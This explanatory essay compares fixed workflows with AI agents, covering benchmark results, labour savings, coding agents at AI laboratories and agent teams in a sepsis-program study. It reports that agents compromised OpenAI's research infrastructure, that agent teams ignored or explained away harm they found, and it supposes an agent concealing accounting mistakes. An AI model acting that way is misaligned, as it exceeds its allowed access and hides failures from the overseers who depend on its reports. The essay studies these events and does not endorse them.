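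This arrangement doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The models didn't need goals of their own and mostly didn't need to choose a course of action, as the availability explanation predicts. But people still followed up the results and decided what to do when a case went wrong. In a clinic that only asks a model questions, for example, the clerk who follows up with the insurer is still acting as an agent.

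### The same tasks with and without an agent

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They tested one language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 19 tasks in two setups that had the same tools for each task. The researchers chose the steps in advance for the fixed workflow, while the agent setup let the model choose them in a ReAct loop. As a baseline, the model also answered each question once without tools. Most of the scores below are the fraction of correct answers.

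| Task | Fixed workflow | Agent | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with patient records | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Applying tax rules | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Average cost of 100 cases | $0.70 | $1.66 | $0.44 |

The fixed workflow did better than the agent on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all of them. Better prompts raised the average for single answers to 0.56, the same as the agent's. Part of the improvement came from prompts that suggested steps to follow, but no prompt can replace access to patient records.

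The results also show why Gwern's proof requires its extra conditions. On seven tasks the agent did worse than the single answer, even though it could have matched it by not using the tools. The tools gave it more ways to succeed, but its calls to them often failed because it wrote them incorrectly.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent. The researchers spent about six weeks building and adjusting the workflows, while the agent ran on a default prompt, so part of the gap reflects human effort. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also an older model when they published. A better model might choose steps as well as the researchers did, and then the workflow's only advantage would be its lower cost.

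Workflows don't always cost less to run than agents. *FlowScout* (2026), which notes that agents may handle similar requests inconsistently, built workflows automatically from records of earlier work. These workflows did better than a ReAct agent but cost at least 24 per cent more to run.

Other comparisons suggest that structure helps, no matter who supplies it. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), three language models turned factory scheduling problems into mathematics, getting 77.8 per cent right in workflows with agents and 68.5 per cent when they answered directly. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) found that an agent doing financial office work was generally more accurate when its instructions left it less freedom. Mathematical reasoning was less of an obstacle than finding the right files, following file-naming rules and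 delivering the results.

This last finding fits one prediction of the necessity explanation, that a substitute might answer well while the work around it goes badly. But the substitute in that case was already an agent, so making a model an agent isn't enough to enable it to follow through.

Fixed workflows have limits too. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which uses one to assign customs codes to goods, recommends them for tasks whose stages are stable and known in advance. Unlike payroll, classifying an unfamiliar product takes judgement at each stage, but the stages themselves can still be written down. Of the tasks in the table, customer service depends most on what another party says next, and there the agent did slightly better than the workflow.

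### Who does the learning in a fixed workflow

Kumar and colleagues also let a stronger model write the workflows. A program ran the current workflow on a set of cases, gave the stronger model some of the failures and prompted it to write a better version. The program kept the new version if the score improved, then repeated the process. On eight tasks, the best of these methods averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for the workflows people wrote.

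Three of the tasks did not need a language model. The stronger model wrote ordinary programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, that found the answers by searching. One of these tasks was trip planning, on which the researchers' own workflow had scored only 0.21. This illustrates Forrester's 1966 argument that an unstructured task may only be one that people don't yet understand.

The finished workflows did not learn, because the learning had already happened while the program was improving them. That process was directed at a goal and used feedback, so it was an optimizer, but none of its parts had to be an agent. The stronger model only answered questions about how to change the code, and a fixed program ran the tests and kept the better version.

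This is some of the best evidence so far that an institution can divide up the work of learning from results, as Drexler proposed. It favours the availability explanation only moderately, because the researchers had supplied a list of cases and a way to score them. A clinic can score a model on whether insurers approve its requests, but it would be much harder to design a score that would detect when the clinic was asking for the wrong scans.

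### Saving labour and solving problems

Firms mostly say they want agents in order to save work. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent of practitioners gave higher productivity as a reason for building their system and 72 per cent gave fewer hours of human work. Only 12 per cent mentioned reducing risk.

A firm with these reasons may choose an agent even if the agent does the job worse. Suppose a clerk spends 20 minutes acting on the model's answer to each insurance request, which costs $10 in wages, while an agent acts on the same answer for $1. The agent makes three more mistakes than the clerk in every hundred requests, and each mistake costs $200, which adds an average of $6 a request. The agent therefore costs $7 a request in total, and the firm saves $3 by using it.

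One way to test whether the problem itself calls for an AI agent is to ask what the clinic would do if the clerk's time were free. If it would go back to asking the model questions and letting the clerk act on the answers, it adopted the agent to save labour. If it would keep the agent, perhaps because the agent detects a missing document within seconds and the patient can't wait, the agent was better at the work. Among practitioners who had compared their system with other software or with people, 83 per cent preferred their system, but speed and wages could explain much of that preference.

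This thought experiment can't show that the work needs no agent at all, because the clerk is an agent. To test that, a firm would have to give the whole job, including exceptions, to a fixed workflow and see whether the workflow handled the requests.

### Habits learned from people

Language models differ from the alternative assumed in the availability explanation because developers train them on text that people wrote, and much of that text describes people pursuing goals, competing for resources and trying to stay alive. An institution that replaces a person with a language model may therefore still bring in some human habits. *The Resource Frame* calls this route the "mimicry channel".

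Models don't copy every human habit. In the laboratory asset markets, they mostly kept the price near its proper level, whereas inexperienced people would have created a bubble. Drexler argues that habits learned from text are also easier to change than biological drives, because they depend on context and further training can modify them. That seems plausible, but a firm that uses a model for thousands of jobs can't easily check which habits each job will bring out.

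Language models can pick up habits from people, which makes it harder to learn from the models' behavior what a task requires. If an agent in an accounts office conceals a mistake, the work may have rewarded concealment, or the model may have learned it from people who conceal their mistakes. Developers could investigate by training the agent not to conceal mistakes and giving it the same work again. If the accounts are as good as before, the work didn't require concealment. If the agent keeps returning to the habit, the more likely cause is how the office measures success.

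## AI laboratories and teams of AI agents in 2026

In 2025 most businesses kept language models inside fixed workflows because they could not yet rely on the models to choose the steps. By 2026 the companies that build the models were giving agents work that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. These companies could have used the same models only to answer questions, so their reasons for using agents matter. For each project, we can ask who set the goal, who judged the result, and what the AI did in between.

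### Research at OpenAI and Google

Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them, read the results and try again. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running them for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026). People still chose the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, though this measure understates planning because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out.

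In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave new estimates of how often agents finish a task unaided. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded an estimated 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

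These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so agents were not doing 46 per cent of the research. A project is also harder to finish unaided than any of its parts. If a project consisted of five two-to-four-hour tasks that succeed or fail independently, agents would complete all five without help only about 2 per cent of the time. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

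Although monitoring takes hours of attention, a fixed program could manage it by prompting a model every ten minutes to check whether the graphs looked healthy, and calling an engineer if they didn't. The 79 per cent is therefore evidence that agents are good at monitoring, but it doesn't show that they are necessary for it.

Agents also posed a risk that a model limited to answering questions would not. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. People made those decisions. OpenAI kept using agents afterwards, so it presumably thought they were worth the trouble.

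According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI generates 75 per cent of new code at Google, up from 25 per cent in October 2024, and human developers then review it. The company is also moving to workflows that give agents more autonomy. Agents and developers together completed a complicated code migration six times faster than a year earlier. The 75 per cent isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI counted tasks that researchers had delegated and Google counted new code. Google's figure also doesn't show how much guidance developers gave before the code was ready to review.

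Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes how the bottleneck at Google's Office of the CTO has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The same seems to happen elsewhere. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard production formula that gives the two equal weight, doubling AI effort alone would raise output by 21 per cent, and no amount of it would raise output by more than 26 per cent.

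It is hard to say what this implies about goals. A reviewer judges someone else's answer, and a good enough model could do that without acting. But a reviewer may also have to take responsibility for the code later, which could keep a person in the job however good the models become.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer's question had exposed. Mathematicians then wanted a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Writing one is laborious because mathematicians skip obvious steps in their proofs and cite centuries of earlier work, little of which existed in Lean. A project at Imperial College London, funded from 2024 to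 2029, planned to assume some of the deeper results at first.

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They ran on a model made by the AI company Anthropic and followed a simplified form of Wiles's proof. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told them what to prioritise. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents found and proved the 29,511 theorems that the finished proof uses.

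The early attempts failed. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, explains that agents lost track of what the others had done and duplicated work. The agents already had a goal, and Lean gave them feedback by rejecting bad proofs, but they also needed a shared record of the work.

They got one from Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia had designed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* how it divides a proof into separate jobs. Suppose the goal is to prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6. One agent can show that this follows from two simpler statements, that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Two other agents can then prove one statement each, without reading anything else. Once both succeed, the platform marks the original statement as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so later changes can't undermine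 a proof that depends on it.

De Prony's workshop also divided mathematics into small jobs, but his mathematicians had worked out all the steps before the adders began. The agents had to find the steps as they went. At 10:10 a.m. on the ninth day, they discovered that a statement was false, corrected it, and finished the whole branch that depended on it by 12:54. Another step, which they had expected to take weeks, took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an agent noticed that one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. This is very close to the trial and revision that the necessity explanation describes.

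### What the automatic check made possible

The agents could work for days with so little supervision because Lean checked every proof. If each of the 29,511 theorems had a one in 1,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that none did would be about one in seven trillion. Human reviewers could not have made errors rare enough by reading 13 million lines of code.

Because Lean checks the proofs, people who have never met can also build on each other's work without needing to trust each other, and so can AI agents. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares the mathematician to a program manager who sets out the structure of a project while people around the world fill in the gaps.

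A computer can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements faithfully expressed what they were meant to. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the goal, the definitions and the main milestones, and leave the rest to agents. A badly chosen intermediate statement may waste time, but it can't make the final theorem false. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic also recompiled the whole proof outside the platform and used a separate tool to confirm that the final statement was the intended one.

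The agents were much less successful at things Lean doesn't check. Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof two weeks later, and Claude reported that roughly two in five theorem statements in the files repeated another word for word, that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files, and that the proof was unreadable as mathematics. The test of success, like Lincoln Electric's payment by the keystroke, left out something people wanted.

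People can also propose smaller projects on Prove2Me, such as converting a textbook into Lean. Chen and colleagues report that six agents, running on two consumer subscriptions, turned a textbook about choosing between uncertain options into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days. An earlier project outside the platform used 30,000 agents to produce 130,000 lines from another textbook, though with an older model.

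Some proofs may be too long for people to convert. One candidate is the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of symmetry much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to Scientific American, it runs to about 15,000 pages across hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In a Lean community discussion (2024), a contributor suggested converting it as a challenge for AI, because getting people to do such a long job would be hopeless. This is an unusual case of availability, in which there were too few people to do the work.

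In a simpler example, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini asked 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The goal was for it to compile the core of the Linux operating system. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code without active human intervention, at a cost of $20,000.

| Project | Who set the goal | What the agents did | How people could judge the result |
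|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research | Researchers | Wrote code, ran and monitored experiments | By deciding which results were worth pursuing |
| Google's software | Developers | Wrote most of the new code | By reviewing the code |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One researcher | Found and proved intermediate theorems | By running Lean |
| Textbooks on Prove2Me | The person who proposed the project | Proved the results in the book | By running Lean, after checking the main statements |
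| C compiler | One researcher | Wrote the program | By trying to compile Linux |

People supplied the goal every time. They stayed closely involved at OpenAI and Google, where somebody has to judge whether a result is good, and mostly stayed out of the Fermat and compiler projects, which had an automatic test. The proof projects were therefore open-ended only in that nobody could have listed the steps beforehand, since people knew exactly what would count as success.

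### Why teams of agents checked less

Dividing up a job can leave nobody responsible for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal.

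The instructions required a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Even with no unnecessary treatment, treating 27 patients costs $108,000 and discharging the other 73 costs $36,500, an average of $1,445 a patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half of the cases.

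Each team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did, which means they missed 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so greater capability did not reliably make teams better or worse.

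Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to somebody else. Averaged over the five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams. After allowing for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

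This analysis can't prove that the lack of checking caused the harm, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not assign it at random. The language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviour explained much less of the gap.

The experiments with different team structures are more convincing. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a safety document written by the project manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable across the tasks.

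The safety lead ran on the same model as the other coders, so the improvement came from changing an assigned goal. This is good evidence that a team of agents needs someone responsible for the whole, and that assigning that responsibility can be enough to create it. A fixed program that always ran the final test and reported the missed patients might also have helped, but the study did not include one.

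There is also some evidence here that a component can bring its own goals to the job. The instructions did not rank saving patients above saving money, yet single agents leaned towards saving patients, presumably because of Anthropic's training. A hospital would probably welcome this when its instructions conflicted, much as people welcome soldiers who would refuse to fire on civilians. But a manager who cared mainly about the budget might call it a bias.

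### Why the laboratories chose agents

The simplest interpretation of these projects is that open-ended work needs agents with assigned goals. The laboratories had excellent models that could answer questions, but they still built agents. OpenAI's staff also switched from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI. OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85 per cent of their AI output with Codex, its coding agent.

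That percentage exaggerates the change, because agents produce far more text per request. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot 20 questions and gets a 500-word answer to each, then gives an agent one job that generates 60,000 words. The agent produces 86 per cent of the text but handles only one of the 21 requests. Still, the lawyer chose to give the agent that job rather than ask the chatbot a 21st question.

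The laboratories also sell agents, so they would want to use them publicly even if a fixed workflow did the job equally well. OpenAI repeats its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an article about why customers will find more work worth paying for, and Anthropic followed its account of Fermat's Last Theorem with an example of what agents on three personal subscriptions could prove in three days. Gwern's point that agents save labour also applies, since a researcher who can run four agents at once has reason to prefer them to a model that waits for the next question.

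The builders also based these organisations on existing ones. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had a project manager, coders and reviewers. In a further experiment, on consulting proposals, a partner delegated through four managers. If engineers copy the organisation of a human office, the resemblance is little evidence of what the work requires, so AI teams modelled on firms add little to the evidence from the firms themselves.

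As a rough illustration, suppose a laboratory would choose agents with probability 0.9 if open-ended work needed them, and 0.7 if it didn't, because of the savings and sales. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3, so someone who started at 50 per cent would raise their probability for the necessity explanation to 56 per cent. Someone who thinks the commercial motives are weak might lower the 0.7 to 0.3 and reach 75 per cent.

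None of these projects compared agents with a design in which the model only answered questions. OpenAI compared one month with another, Google counted how much of its new code AI had written, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with several. The proof projects had no control groups. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of their platform from that of better models, since both improved at once. They also exclude ordinary chatbots, but only because a chatbot on a web page can't run the code needed to contact the platform. A short program could contact the platform for it.

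Such a program would make a good test. It could keep the list of unproved statements, ask a model to prove each one, run Lean on the answer and save whatever passed. After several failures, it could ask the model to correct the statement or split it into smaller ones. This would apply Drexler's division of labour to mathematics, since the system as a whole would pursue a goal and learn from its results while the model only answered questions. The necessity explanation predicts that, with the same model and budget, the program would stall where the agents had to abandon a plan or recognise that an old proof solved a new problem. If the program finished the theorem about as quickly as the agents did, giving the model a goal and letting it act would have added little.
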